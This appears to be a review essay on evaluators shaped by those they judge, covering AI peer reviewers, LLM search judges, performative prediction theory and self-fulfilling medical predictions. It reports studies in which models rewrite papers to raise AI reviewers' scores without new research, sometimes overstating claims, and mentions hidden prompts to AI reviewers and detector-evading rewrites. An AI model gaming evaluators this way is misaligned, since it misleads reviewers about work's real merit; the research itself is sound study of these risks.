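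These reviews resembled each other slightly more than the rest did, even when they were about different papers. The difference was larger in a controlled test in which AI agents reviewed 60 of the papers. On a measure where identical texts score 1, AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. Some of this similarity arose because the agents used only two models and one prompt. The measure compares wording and topics, so two similar reviews could still disagree about a paper's merits.

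AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) note in *Review Arcade* that the human reviewers in this sample had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. An AI reviewer therefore agreed with a human about as well as another human did. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out across several reviewers, whereas AI errors tend to go in the same direction. A revision that raises one AI reviewer's score may therefore raise the others' scores too.

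They tested this by having a model rewrite the 60 papers in response to an AI review, with no new experiments and nobody checking the result, at a cost of about 25 cents a paper. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, and the papers became 6.5% more similar to each other. As with the language models that competed for search rankings, some of this convergence would probably occur whatever the evaluator rewarded, because the same few models rewrote every paper.

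Hatzel and colleagues got weaker results with 984 papers on language technology. They used one model as both reviewer and editor and put each paper through ten rounds of revision. When they allowed only superficial changes, 36% of scores rose and 22% fell. When the model scored unedited papers a second time, 27% of scores rose and 28% fell, so the revisions did help, but much of the movement was noise. With a prompt based on the one Baumann and colleagues used, the effect did not reach the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. Letting the editor invent evidence helped less than superficial changes did, perhaps because the inventions clashed with the rest of the paper or because the model mostly declined to make things up.

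Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, found a much larger effect. Their system repeatedly revised how a paper presented its work, used AI reviews as feedback and kept only the versions that did better. It was not supposed to change the experiments, results or scientific content. Across three reviewer models, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and about three-quarters of the papers gained at least a full point. Changing how a paper framed its contribution worked better than polishing its sentences. When a different model reviewed the paper, the average gain was 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 for the same papers when the models matched. So self-preference may add to the benefit, but most of the gain carried over to other models.

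All three studies found that rewriting a paper can raise AI reviewers' scores without new research, at least under some conditions, but they disagree about how easily. The gain depends heavily on the method. When Yang and colleagues tried a single rewrite like the one Baumann and colleagues used, scores rose by only about 0.3 points. Keeping the best of several versions also favours versions that scored well by luck, though in their tests the scores from repeated reviews of the same paper varied by far less than the average gain.

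### Whether rewriting improves the work

A clearer paper deserves a somewhat better score, so a higher score after rewriting doesn't prove that anyone has gamed the reviewer. The best test would be to have human experts review both versions. None of the three studies did this, and Hatzel and colleagues call for it as the next step.

The evidence they do have is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found that their rewritten papers used more cautious words, such as "may", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". They accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but found that most of the more substantial additions were interpretations the results did not support. Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of papers without knowing which was the original. By the researchers' threshold, only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. Methods and experiments had hardly changed, but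 conclusions and main claims often had. The comparison did not measure whether the new claims were stronger, but if they were, the papers scored higher while becoming less accurate.

The gains from presentation were also limited. When a paper's weakness was a concrete gap, such as testing a method on a single dataset, its score levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. AI reviewers still responded to missing evidence, but the new framing influenced them too.

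AI feedback can improve work when authors act on it themselves. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports on pilots at two 2026 conferences where authors received comments from a Google tool. Of the participants, 92.1% found the feedback helpful and 87.3% thought it had made their paper clearer. Among theory-paper authors, 35.4% discovered gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures are self-reported, but fixing a gap in an argument improves a paper whether or not its score changes.

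Résumés are harder to classify. Xu and colleagues cite work by Emma Wiles and co-authors, who found that algorithmic help with writing a résumé improved the writing and increased hiring. A clear summary can help an employer notice a real skill, but it doesn't give the applicant new ones. If everybody has the same help, employers can no longer tell from a résumé who writes well.

### Whether authors and applicants do this at scale

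Most of the results so far come from experiments in which researchers did the rewriting. These experiments show what applicants and authors could gain from rewriting, but not how many have tried it.

AI evaluators are already used in peer review. The AAAI conference gave its 2026 submissions official AI reviews alongside the human ones, for less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, in a survey with 5,834 responses, authors, reviewers and organisers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Some reviewers also use AI against the rules. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking a ban on AI that the reviewers had explicitly accepted. Authors therefore have reason to expect that an AI may review their paper even where the rules forbid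 it.

AI help can also change outcomes. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an earlier study of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%. AI help may also change what reviewers look for. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR mentioned originality and clarity less often than unassisted reviews, and focused more on substance and replicability. But the unassisted reviews came from an earlier year, so reviewers' priorities may have changed for other reasons. Reviews at a second conference also showed little change.

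Evidence about authors is thinner. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for AI writing in both papers and reviews. At the latest ICLR in their data, 26.65% of reviews contained substantial AI text, but only 3.31% of papers did. Their detector relies on vocabulary typical of certain OpenAI models and may miss text from other models, so the true shares could be higher.

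Sharma and colleagues also looked for self-preference in real reviews and found none after controlling for paper quality. Without that control, AI-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The gap was larger for AI-assisted papers because they were more often weak, and AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers in general.

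This result limits what the experiments can show. But in the real reviews, people were usually involved in writing both the paper and the review, and the two sides may have used different models, so fully automatic reviewing could turn out differently. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a simulation in which AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written papers on the same topics. When people compared 15 of the pairs without knowing who wrote each paper, they chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. However, the researchers had picked the pairs in which the AI reviewers most strongly favoured the AI paper, so this comparison is little evidence about typical pairs.

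Some authors try to influence AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, notes that researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. Rewriting a paper to suit an AI reviewer is much harder to count, because the result looks like ordinary editing. The survey finds strong evidence that people use AI to write and review at scale and that they can manipulate AI reviews. It finds much less direct evidence of how authors adapt once conferences introduce safeguards, or of how today's papers and reviews shape later evaluators.

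The gap in evidence is wider for hiring. Xu and colleagues cite reports that applicants and employers both use language models, but they did not follow any real applications or measure how often both sides use the same model. Goergen and colleagues showed that applicants who think an AI will assess them change how they describe themselves, so at least some of them probably also use an AI for the wording.

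### Search systems that contain their own judge

In search research, developers can build the evaluator into the system it evaluates. A search system finds and ranks documents, and researchers compare systems by how relevant their top results are. Human assessors used to judge relevance, but LLM judges can now do much of this judging. In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz describes how developers also use such judges inside their systems, for example to reorder results or select training data.

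Dietz reports that when developers use an LLM judge to reorder a search system's results, human assessors also find the new order better. By the definitions used for students and job applicants, this is improvement, at least at first.

The problem starts when many developers use the same AI judge's signals to build their systems. Researchers first confirm that the judge agrees with human assessors about the systems that exist at the time. Developers then find that the judge's signals improve their systems, and most adopt them. The judge now has to rank systems that already contain its own preferences, or close copies of them, and nobody has checked it against human assessors on such systems. A system may come first because it imitates the judge most closely, even if people would find another more useful. The leaderboard doesn't show this, so more developers copy the winner.

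Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by keywords. If researchers define the relevant documents for a search as the first 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 will get a perfect score, even if people would judge those documents irrelevant.

Researchers could try to prevent this by using several judges, judges from different companies, or varied prompts. Dietz argues that none of these will work for long, because developers can build anything in the evaluator into their own systems. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. Dietz makes an exception for human judgment, provided that people assess the current systems afresh each time. Developers can't build in judgments that people haven't made yet, though they can imitate old ones.

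Dietz's argument is about incentives, and Dietz names no leaderboard that has already gone wrong in this way. The argument also assumes that human assessors keep their own standards. The markers in the hypothetical essay example came to expect long words after years of reading them, and search assessors who spend years with AI-ordered results might likewise come to see that order as normal. Still, Dietz identifies a danger that the résumé and peer-review experiments could not show. Even if the judge never changes and was accurate when first tested, its rankings can become less reliable because the systems it ranks have changed.

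## What happens when an evaluator is retrained on people who have adapted to it

Laura Dietz considered a judge that stays the same while the systems it ranks change. Most AI evaluators change too, because developers retrain them on newer data, which people's adaptation has already shaped. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues that founded the field, showed when repeated retraining stops changing an evaluator and how far the resulting evaluator can be from the best one available.

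### The main terms

In the theory, θ (theta) stands for a model's settings, such as the weights an essay engine gives to word length and grammar. A data point *z* is one case, such as an essay's measured features together with the teacher's mark. The loss *ℓ(z; θ)* measures how wrong the model is about that case. A common choice is the squared error. If the engine predicts a 4 and the teacher gives a 6, the loss is (6 − 4)² = 4.

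Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from the same source whichever model the developers choose. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed source with a distribution map, *D(θ)*, a function from a model θ to the data that people produce once the model is in use. If θ is an engine that rewards long words, *D(θ)* describes the essays and marks after students have learned the vocabulary lists.

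A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

*PR(θ)* = the average of *ℓ(z; θ)* over cases *z* drawn from *D(θ)*

Because θ appears twice in this formula, developers can lower the risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, which means fitting the evaluator better to people as they are now, and steering, which means changing people so they are easier to predict.

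Retraining uses only learning. The developers put a model θₜ into use, collect the data it produces, and choose whichever model has the lowest average loss on those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of *ℓ(z; θ)* over *D(θₜ)*

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θₛ (stable) = the θ that minimises the average of *ℓ(z; θ)* over *D(θₛ)*

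θₒ (optimal) = the θ that minimises *PR(θ)*

A model is stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produced. It is optimal if it does at least as well as any other when each model is judged on the data that model would produce. Stability is therefore much easier to check, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. The developers collect current data, retrain, and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, they would have to know how people would respond to models that nobody has used.

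Strategic classification, in which people spend money or effort to change their features, is a special case of performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that the usual models of strategic behaviour start from what people want, while performative prediction mostly assumes only that their response changes smoothly as the evaluator changes. The response can therefore have any cause, including honest effort or discouragement.

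### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a college course. Suppose half the students took a preparatory class. Without predictions, 70% of the prepared students pass and 30% of the others do. The college then starts telling students their predicted chance of passing. High predictions encourage them to work, and low ones discourage them. For every ten points the prediction is above or below 50%, the real chance of passing rises or falls by two points.

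*X* is +1 for prepared students and −1 for the others. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θ*X*, so θ is the weight it gives to preparation. The real chance is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where μ = 0.2 is the effect of preparation without any predictions and ε = 0.2 is the strength of the feedback.

Ordinary learning from the old records gives θ = 0.2, which means predictions of 70% and 30%. Once students hear these predictions, the pass rates become 74% and 26%. Retraining on the new results gives θ = 0.24, and repeating the process gives 0.248 and then values closer and closer to 0.25.

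| Model | Predicted pass rates (prepared / others) | Resulting pass rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, θ = 0.2 | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.194 |
| After one retraining, θ = 0.24 | 74% / 26% | 74.8% / 25.2% | 0.189 |
| Stable model, θ = 0.25 | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% / 16.7% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.183 |

In general, the stable model is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε).

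The stable model's prediction of 25% for an unprepared student is accurate, but the figure would have been 30% without the predictions. The college's criterion, preparation, now has a quarter more weight than it had at the start, and the latest results fully support that weight.

The optimal model's predictions are wrong. It gives unprepared students a 16.7% chance of passing, when 23.3% of them will pass. It still has the lowest average error because it pushes the two groups' pass rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when a group nearly always passes or nearly always fails. This is steering, and it makes the model optimal only in prediction error. Unprepared students do worse under this model than under any other in the table.

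Retraining never reaches the optimal model because each round treats students' current behaviour as fixed. If the college switched to the optimal model and then retrained it, the weight would fall back towards 0.25.

The feedback can also work in the other direction. Suppose the college gives extra teaching to students with low predictions, so that ε is −0.2. Retraining then gives the criterion weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and so on, settling at about 0.167. The predictions are self-defeating, but the criterion's weight falls only slightly. In this example, weak feedback changes how much a criterion counts without making it dominant or removing it.

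### When retraining settles down

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can be right even if people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument. Suppose a candidate would get 30% of the vote after a forecast of 0%, and 80% after a forecast of 100%. If the result changes gradually as the forecast rises, some forecast in between must equal the result it causes. The argument proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will reach it.

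Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining does reach a stable model under three conditions, each of which has a number attached.

The loss must be strongly convex, which means that a plot of a model's average loss against its settings is a bowl that bends upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ (gamma). The bowl has one lowest point, and the loss soon becomes large as the settings move away from it.

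The loss must also be smooth, so that a small change in the data only slightly changes the slope of the bowl. The number β (beta) limits how much the slope can change.

Finally, people's response must be weak enough. The number ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance. If the data before and after the change are two piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

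If ε is less than γ/β, retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point. A change of one unit in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the bowl by at most εβ and moves its lowest point by at most εβ/γ. Since εβ/γ is below 1 when ε is less than γ/β, each retraining changes the model less than the one before. After *k* rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times what it was at the start. In the college example, the distance shrinks by a factor of five each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

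Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold. Without strong convexity, the model can swing endlessly even if people respond to it only slightly. In one of the paper's examples, the model is a number between −1 and 1, the outcome is ε times that number, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times the model. If the outcome is positive, however small, the loss is lowest when the model is −1, and if the outcome is negative, it is lowest when the model is 1. Unless the model starts at exactly 0, retraining makes it jump between −1 and 1 forever. Without smoothness, a slight shift in the data can also cause a large change in the model.

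If a model's predictions affect people's behavior too strongly, the predictions can keep growing with each retraining instead of settling. Moritz Hardt gives the example of a video site in a 2026 paper. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute adds half a minute because the site promotes videos with high predictions. Starting from 0, the predictions go to 10, 15, 17.5 and eventually settle at 20. If each predicted minute instead adds a minute and a half, they go to 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing until something outside the model, such as the length of the day, stops them.

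There may also be no stable model if people's treatment changes abruptly at a cut-off. Suppose a school gives extra help to any student whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. In an extreme case, all students are alike, and they graduate with help and fail without it. If the model predicts 0%, everyone gets help and graduates. Retraining on that year gives a prediction of 100%, so nobody gets help and everyone fails. The next prediction is 0% again, and the model is wrong every year. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that graduation rates in Wisconsin's public schools differed sharply on either side of such a cut-off, though less extremely than in this example.

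### How good a stable model is

The original paper also limits how far a stable model can be from an optimal one:

distance between θₒ and θₛ ≤ 2*L*ε/γ

*L* is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The weaker people's response, the closer the two models must be, and if people don't respond at all, the models are the same. In the college example, they are 0.083 apart.

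This guarantee is reassuring only when ε is small, because a large ε allows the two models to be far apart. Fybish and Susnjak note that a stable model can even have the highest possible performative risk. A model with low risk can still produce bad outcomes for the people it judges, as the unprepared students show. Fybish and Susnjak also report a concern that models trained on the results of earlier models tend to rely more and more on the majority, leaving smaller groups under-represented.

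### A simulation of credit scoring

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on data from 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. A simulated lender used ten features to predict who would default. Simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. The applicants knew the lender's weights and shifted each of these features by ε times its weight, in whichever direction lowered their predicted risk. These changes were all gaming, because they didn't affect the applicants' real chance of default.

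Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small, but never settled when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, where the researchers could plot the whole path, the model stopped close to the optimum when the response was weak and swung back and forth when it was strong.

Among the values tested, only ε = 0.01 was low enough for the theorem to guarantee this result. At that value, a weight of 1 makes applicants change a feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is hardly any gaming. Retraining also settled at other small values of ε, so the theorem's conditions seem stricter than necessary here. If one of them is broken, retraining may still settle, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

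The simulation used real borrowers' records, but the researchers chose the formula for how applicants respond. It therefore shows what retraining would do if applicants followed that formula, but it can't test whether they do.

### Slow responses and several evaluators

In the basic theory, people respond fully to the latest model and forget earlier ones. Teachers who have spent years building lessons around an essay-scoring engine are unlikely to do that. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In one of its examples, the best-informed group adapts to the current model, the next group to the model before it, and so on. The people being evaluated have then prepared for different versions of the evaluator, and the least informed are always adapting to outdated criteria.

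Retraining has settled in this setting only when the model is the best one for the current data and people have also stopped changing. Memory can make this harder to reach. In an example from Brown and colleagues, if the outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the model's last prediction, retraining settles at 2.5. If memory also adds 0.6 times the previous outcome, the predictions grow without limit, because the retrained model predicts that previous outcome and the two effects add up to 1.2 times it. Memory therefore lowers the feedback strength below which retraining settles in this example from 1 to ½.

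Developers could instead wait to retrain until people have finished adapting. Brown and colleagues found that when groups in a population respond at different speeds, waiting takes about as long overall but needs fewer rounds of retraining.

Having several evaluators can have a similar effect to memory. If applicants respond with a strength of 0.6 to each of two employers' models, and both employers learn from the same pool of applicants, the combined feedback is again 1.2, so the models don't settle, although each would have alone. Research on competing evaluators, reviewed by Kehrenberg and colleagues, found that their models reach a joint equilibrium if the losses are well behaved and the responses weak enough, but can behave chaotically otherwise. In equilibrium, each employer's model is the best one for the applicants that all the models together have produced. An employer may therefore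 learn to reward something mainly because applicants have adapted to other employers.

### When the feedback is strong

Farina and Perdomo (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about strong feedback. A single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute, but they show that developers can still get a stable mixture of models and pick one at random each time. Developers can build this mixture with any learning method whose average error catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The proof holds however people respond, including when there are cut-offs, memory or several evaluators.

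One such method, for squared error, is to retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), an earlier paper, had also found that using past data can help retraining to settle. In the school example, this method makes the predictions go 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on, approaching 50%. But the students are no better off, because the predictions keep landing on either side of the cut-off, so every other year group still gets no help and fails.

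In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) argues that retraining tends to recover the "stable signal", the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as a video's intrinsic quality. If a click depends 90% on how prominently the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality, because the display effect only reflects the previous model while quality adds new information in every round. With these proportions, the remaining error shrinks by about a tenth each round, so it takes around seven rounds to halve.

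When feedback is strong enough to make predictions grow without limit under retraining, Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions. In the example where each predicted minute adds a minute and a half of watch time, a suitable penalty divides every new prediction by three. The prediction then settles at 6.7 minutes for a video worth 10 minutes on its merits, and at 13.3 for one worth 20. Both are far below the actual watch times, but they still put the better video first, which is enough for ranking.

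This result depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item, so it doesn't show that strong feedback rarely entrenches bad criteria in general. Suppose a third video is worth only 8 minutes but has a striking thumbnail, so each predicted minute adds two more minutes. With the same penalty, its prediction settles at 8, above the prediction for the video worth 10. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences and show that the outcome need not follow the stable signal. People who can adapt most easily would gain in the same way.

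The stable signal is anything in the outcome that the current model does not influence, and it need not be quality. If teachers have always overrated long words, an essay-scoring engine retrained on their marks will learn that preference as faithfully as it would learn good judgment. And if the engine has gradually changed what teachers like, their marks no longer contain a signal independent of it.

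Hardt also shows how developers could measure the feedback from their own records. In the college example, the weight rises by 0.04 at the first retraining and by 0.008 at the second. The second change divided by the first is 0.2, which equals ε, and the developers can then work out that the weight would have been 0.2 without feedback. They would need to keep only three successive models. The method fails if students or courses are also changing for other reasons, because it can't separate those changes from the effect of the predictions.

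### Changing conditions and missing measurements

The basic theory rules out such changes by assuming a fixed distribution map, which means that a given model always produces the same data, whether a college uses it this year or in ten years. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) drops this assumption. In its framework, part of the data responds to the evaluator and the rest changes for outside reasons, such as new policies or market forces. The stable model therefore changes over time, and retraining has to keep up with it.

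Data that the model does not affect dilute the feedback, so retraining can cope with a stronger response from the people who do adapt. If half the data are unaffected, the limit on ε doubles. But if the unaffected data change quickly, the evaluator is always fitted to past conditions. Lee and Zrnic prove that the extra error from retraining grows at most in proportion to the total distance that the stable model moves.

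Researchers know very little about what real distribution maps look like. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records one. To collect one, researchers would have to deploy many different models and watch how people respond to each, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical. It could also take years per model, since loan applicants, for example, need time to learn what a new rule rewards and change their finances. Retraining until an evaluator settles could take just as long, even when the theorem guarantees that only a few rounds are needed.

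Most of the theory also assumes that people can respond to a model's exact settings, which they seldom know. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that this is unlikely "unless the population being modelled consists mostly of data scientists". In some newer versions, people respond only to what the model does, which fits a public score better than a secret one. None of this theory covers the job applicants who adapted to criteria they had only imagined, since their behaviour might stay the same whatever the developers changed.

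The Kenyan phone experiment measured part of how real people change their behavior in response to an algorithm, but only over a week at a time. Nobody has published an estimate of ε, the sensitivity of people's behavior to changes in the evaluator, that would show whether retraining essay-scoring engines, hiring tools or AI reviewers should converge, oscillate or diverge.

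## Why an evaluator's own data can fail to show that its criteria are wrong

Developers usually check an evaluator by comparing its predictions with later outcomes. But if people respond to the predictions, the evaluator helps produce the outcomes it is checked against. It can then do well even if a different evaluator would have been far better.

### A forecast that passes the tests and is still the worst available

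Forecasts are usually judged by their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the predicted event happens in 70% of the cases given a 70% chance. A stricter version requires this within each of many groups of people. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that developers can meet even strict versions of the calibration standard when predictions change outcomes, however people respond, though developers may have to choose at random between several predictions.

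Perdomo also proves that such a forecast can have the highest possible performative risk. In the example, everyone gets the same prediction *p*, say for their chance of passing a course. If *p* is at most 0.5, the real chance of passing is *p* + 0.01. If *p* is above 0.5, the real chance is *p* − 0.01.

No fixed prediction is correct. 51% of students pass if the college announces 50%, but only 50% pass if it announces 51%. So the college tosses a coin for each student and announces either 50% or 50.1%. Of the students who hear 50%, 51% pass, and of those who hear 50.1%, 49.1% pass. The average prediction and the overall pass rate are then both 50.05%. Only a check that separated the two predictions would find the errors, and the college can make the predictions as close together as it likes.

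| Prediction | Share who pass | Squared error when in use | Squared error on records from the 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| About 50% | About 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A developer looking for a better forecast would test the alternatives on existing records, as in the last column. Half the students in those records passed, so a forecast that everyone will fail is wrong half the time. It looks twice as bad as the current forecast, although in use its error would be 25 times smaller. The developer can't learn this without announcing a different prediction to real students.

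Predictions of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, although almost everybody fails when the prediction is 0% and passes when it is 100%. This example is extreme because the announced prediction almost completely determines the result. It proves that calibration guarantees very little once people respond to predictions, but not that calibrated evaluators are usually poor. In the earlier college example with weak feedback, the stable model's error was only slightly above the lowest possible.

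### Retraining that makes things worse each time

Retraining can also lead to the worst model. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which retraining settles on a single model, the one with the highest performative risk.

Their example is abstract, but the same mathematics can describe an exam that gives a practical skill a weight *w*, between 0 and 1. Let *z* be the amount of the skill that candidates have. The examiners gain *w* × *z* from testing it and lose *w*²/2. Candidates practise the skill in proportion to its weight, so that *z* is 0.75 × *w*.

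With a weight of 1, candidates have 0.75 of the skill and the net value is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The examiners then find that the best weight for candidates like these is 0.75, which on the current data would raise the value to 0.28. But candidates respond to the lower weight by practising less, and the value falls to 0.14. The next revision reduces the weight to 0.56 and the value to 0.08. Eventually the exam ignores the skill, no candidate has it, and the value is zero, the lowest that any weight could give.

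The latest data supported each of these changes. By the end, the data also support leaving the skill out, because testing for a skill that no candidate has is pointless. In this case the loop removes a useful criterion instead of preserving a bad one.

This happens in the example when the strength of the response, here 0.75, is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, dropping the skill really is the best choice. Above 1, retraining increases the weight instead of reducing it. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated back and can't tell whether outsiders would find them reasonable.

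### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how this could happen in medicine. In their hypothetical case, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

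Suppose half the hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, suppose 50% survive that long with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The new policy then lowers six-month survival in the second group from 50% to 30% without raising it in the first.

Researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, patient deaths widen the gap between the two groups, which raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70 and makes the model look better.

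A calibration check would at first show an error, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients who now survive 30% of the time. But if the developers retrain the model on the new records, it will correctly predict 30%, the hospital will go on treating the same patients, and the check will no longer show an error. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then in their setting it has not changed outcomes, because treatment has either stayed the same or changed only for patients whom it doesn't affect.

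A falling AUC can be equally misleading. If doctors prevent the heart attacks that a model predicts, the model will look less accurate, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw it even though it is saving lives.

van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, and their proofs cover a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. In their simulations, harmful models could keep or improve their AUC without unusually large treatment effects. They also found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance.

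### Outcomes that nobody sees

Doctors face a version of this problem with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. They use tests of brain damage to predict whether a patient could recover. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that the prediction then appears correct whether it was or not. Even patients who would have died anyway provide no evidence, because nobody can tell which ones they are.

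Some patients with a poor prognosis have recovered because doctors continued treatment, and by one estimate an established test has a false positive rate of 7.7%. Doctors rarely find out that a poor prognosis was wrong, but they do find out when they predicted a recovery and the patient survives with severe brain damage. Mertens and colleagues worry that this imbalance may push doctors and researchers towards ever more pessimistic predictions.

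A new test can appear accurate because it repeats an established test's mistakes. Suppose the established test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and doctors withdraw treatment. The poor outcome that follows will make a new test that gave the same prediction look correct. An algorithm trained on these records will also learn the established test's errors as correct predictions. Keeping the new test's results from the treating doctors prevents those results from influencing the outcomes used to assess the test, but according to a review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported doing so. Researchers also can't simply continue treatment to see who recovers, since that could leave patients alive in a condition that they and their families would find unacceptable.

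An employer using hiring software can discover that it hired the wrong person, but it seldom learns that it rejected a good one, because it usually has no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose it hires 100 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of those hired do well. If 80% of the rejected applicants would also have done well, choosing at random would have worked equally well, but the employer couldn't see this in its data. It can check whether high-scoring employees do better than low-scoring ones, but this comparison provides little evidence about applicants far below the cut-off. Retraining the software on employees' records doesn't solve the problem, because those records also exclude the rejected applicants.

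A criterion that was right at first can also go out of date unnoticed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If ECMO improves, some of the excluded patients might benefit from it, but the hospital won't find out because none of them receive it.

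### When the only check is human judgment

No later event shows what mark an essay deserved, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan. Developers of essay-scoring engines therefore mostly compare the engines' scores with human marks. The theory of performative prediction can represent marks that change in response to the engine, but it treats the human marks as correct. If an engine has changed what teachers like, even a performatively optimal engine is only the best at predicting their new tastes.

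Suppose two essays are equally good, but the writer of one used a memorised list of long words. At first, teachers give both essays a 4. The engine gives the plain one a 4 and the other a 5, so comparing its scores with the teachers' reveals the mistake. Ten years later, teachers who are used to the style give similar essays a 4 and a 5, the same scores as the engine. The engine seems to have become more accurate, although neither it nor the quality of the essays has changed. Adding a second marker won't help if that person's standards have changed in the same way.

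No known study has tracked essay markers' standards over the years after a scoring engine was introduced, so this step in the loop remains an argument without direct evidence. Some indirect evidence suggests that AI is changing what people are used to. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that words ChatGPT favours are becoming more common in conversation, and quotes the view that people "get used to" its predictable style. But people who use a word more often don't necessarily give essays higher marks for using it.

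Familiarity can also make markers stricter, as it did for Pearson's raters once they had seen the same template several times. If teachers grow tired of the long words, their marks will become evidence against the engine's criterion, and the feedback loop will undermine that criterion. The error stays hidden only if markers come to like the long words that the engine rewards.

### What counts as human writing

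Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem with their reference sets, the texts that developers label as human. To get past a detector, writers can have a second model rewrite an AI draft until it no longer looks artificial. If a journal publishes the result under a person's name, developers may later use it as an example of human writing.

TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reported a study in September 2026 that makes this argument. The study is by Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist and the founder of HumanizeMy.ai, which, judging by its name, sells the kind of rewriting in question. TechRadar calls the study open but names no journal, and no paper describing its methods seems to be available.

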